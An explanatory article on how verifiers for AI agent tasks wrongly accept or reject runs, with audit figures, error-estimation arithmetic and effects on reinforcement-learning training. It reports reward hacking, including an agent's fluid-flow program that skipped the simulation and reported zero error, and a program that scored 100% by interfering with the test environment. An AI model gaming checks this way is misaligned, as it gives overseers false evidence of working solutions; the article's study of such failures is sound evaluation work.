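Liu and colleagues' methods show why excessive strictness is easier to notice. In one task, three models independently produced identical currency amounts that contradicted the reference, because the reference included a scale factor that the specification never defined. Agreement among failed runs suggests that a definition is too strict, but doesn't prove it. In another case, four solutions agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The program that generated the answers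 had repaired a shape whose outline crossed itself, but the program that graded them had not.

Solving each case by the method that the specification prescribed and measuring the error revealed four tolerances that the method couldn't meet. An agent that followed the instructions would therefore have failed. Running the reference solution hadn't revealed this, partly because the reference and the verifier could share the same assumptions.

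The false acceptances were harder to find. One task asked for a program that simulates fluid flow. An agent submitted a 134-line program that evaluated formulas printed in the specification instead of simulating the flow, and it always reported zero for an important measure of error. Once the researchers renamed one output field, the program passed every check. The verifier used the error value the program reported, when it should have calculated that value from the program's results.

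Sampling probably accounts for most of the disagreement about hand-written verifiers. The reports on Agents' Last Exam are the best evidence that looseness is more common, because they come from an audit that looked for both kinds of error. Sampling doesn't explain why model-written verifiers are strict, since VerifierBench tested them on many valid and invalid cases for the same tasks. A simpler explanation is that human authors have usually seen their verifier pass at least one correct solution, whereas many of the models wrote theirs without that feedback.

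The source of the cases also affects how accurate a verifier appears. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 65 imitation websites for testing agents. Their verifier programs were right on 98.9% of 549 constructed cases, which were divided equally among successful human demonstrations, demonstrations cut off before the last required step, and empty cases. When people checked 120 runs by real agents, the programs were right on only 88.9%. Real agents make more unusual mistakes than stopping before the last step, and they also find more unusual solutions than those in the human demonstrations.

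To measure both errors on real work, an evaluator should check a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures. Suppose a verifier passes 530 of 1,000 runs and fails 470. The evaluator reads 50 runs from each group, and finds 2 wrong passes and 10 wrong failures. Scaled up, this suggests about 21 false acceptances and 94 false rejections:

correct runs = 530 − 21 + 94 = 603

The verifier accepts about 84% of correct runs (509 of 603) and 5% of incorrect ones (21 of 397). The true success rate is about 60%, but checking only the failures would have given an estimate of 62%, and checking only the passes would have given 51%.

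### What each error does to training

Many developers use verifiers to train agents as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, and training makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward comes from the verifier, the verifier's errors can change what the agent learns.

Random errors mostly slow learning down. With the verifier from the score example, a correct run earns an average reward of 0.85 and an incorrect one 0.05. The gap is 0.80 instead of 1, but correct runs still earn more. The errors in the audits were not random, however. The same kind of solution passes or fails every time, so an agent can learn which kinds pass.

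A systematic false rejection teaches an agent to avoid a valid solution. If the invoice verifier rejects subfolders, the agent will learn to file everything in one folder, which does little harm. But if it rejects every correct solution, the agent learns nothing from the task. Group relative policy optimisation, a common training method, compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task, so when all of them fail, none is better than average. The 75 verifiers from GPT-6 Astra that rejected everything would have made about a third of the tasks useless for training.

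A systematic false acceptance can teach an agent to do the wrong thing, especially when the wrong thing is easier. On 23 of the τ²-bench airline tasks, an agent could learn that it doesn't have to answer the customer. Zhang and colleagues cite an extreme case in which a program that solved no tasks scored 100% on three coding benchmarks because it could interfere with the environment where the tests ran. Developers call learning to exploit such gaps *reward hacking*. Liu and colleagues cite Helff and colleagues (2026), who report that training on verifiable rewards can lead to reward hacking.

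Which error does more damage depends partly on how hard the task is. In group relative policy optimisation, the score for an attempt is

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a hard task, all of them incorrect, and the verifier accepts one. That attempt scores +2.65 and the others −0.38, so training on the task only teaches the agent to repeat a mistake. If all eight attempts at an easy task are correct and the verifier rejects one, that attempt scores −2.65. False acceptances are therefore most harmful on tasks the agent rarely gets right, and false rejections are most harmful on tasks it almost always gets right.

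Some developers instead let an agent try until the verifier accepts an attempt, and keep the result as an answer or a training example. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan that false acceptances limit the accuracy this can reach. The share of accepted attempts that are correct is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If 10% of attempts are correct, the share of accepted attempts that are correct is 0.085 / 0.130, or 65%, for the verifier from the score example. Making more attempts doesn't raise this share, because each has the same chance of being a false acceptance. Halving the false acceptance rate to 2.5% raises it to 79%. Accepting only half as many correct attempts, with the false acceptance rate still at 5%, would lower it from 65% to 49%.

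Some of the worst training examples are runs that would pass even if the agent did nothing. Pham-Dinh and colleagues excluded these when generating practice runs for a small model by keeping a run only if the check failed on the initial state and held on the final one. Fine-tuning on 3,128 of the accepted runs, with some variations, raised the model's success on single interactions, such as setting a filter, by 24.9 percentage points on websites it hadn't seen. The model learned by imitating these runs, not through reinforcement learning, and the researchers didn't compare their rule with a less careful check. Zhang and colleagues likewise leave to future work whether their more accurate verifiers lead to better results when a system uses them to improve itself.

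A developer should test a verifier before training and keep checking samples of the runs it accepts as training goes on. The near misses used in the first test come from mistakes that people or earlier agents made, while training rewards any new mistakes the verifier accepts. The developer should add each false acceptance to the test cases before repairing the verifier.
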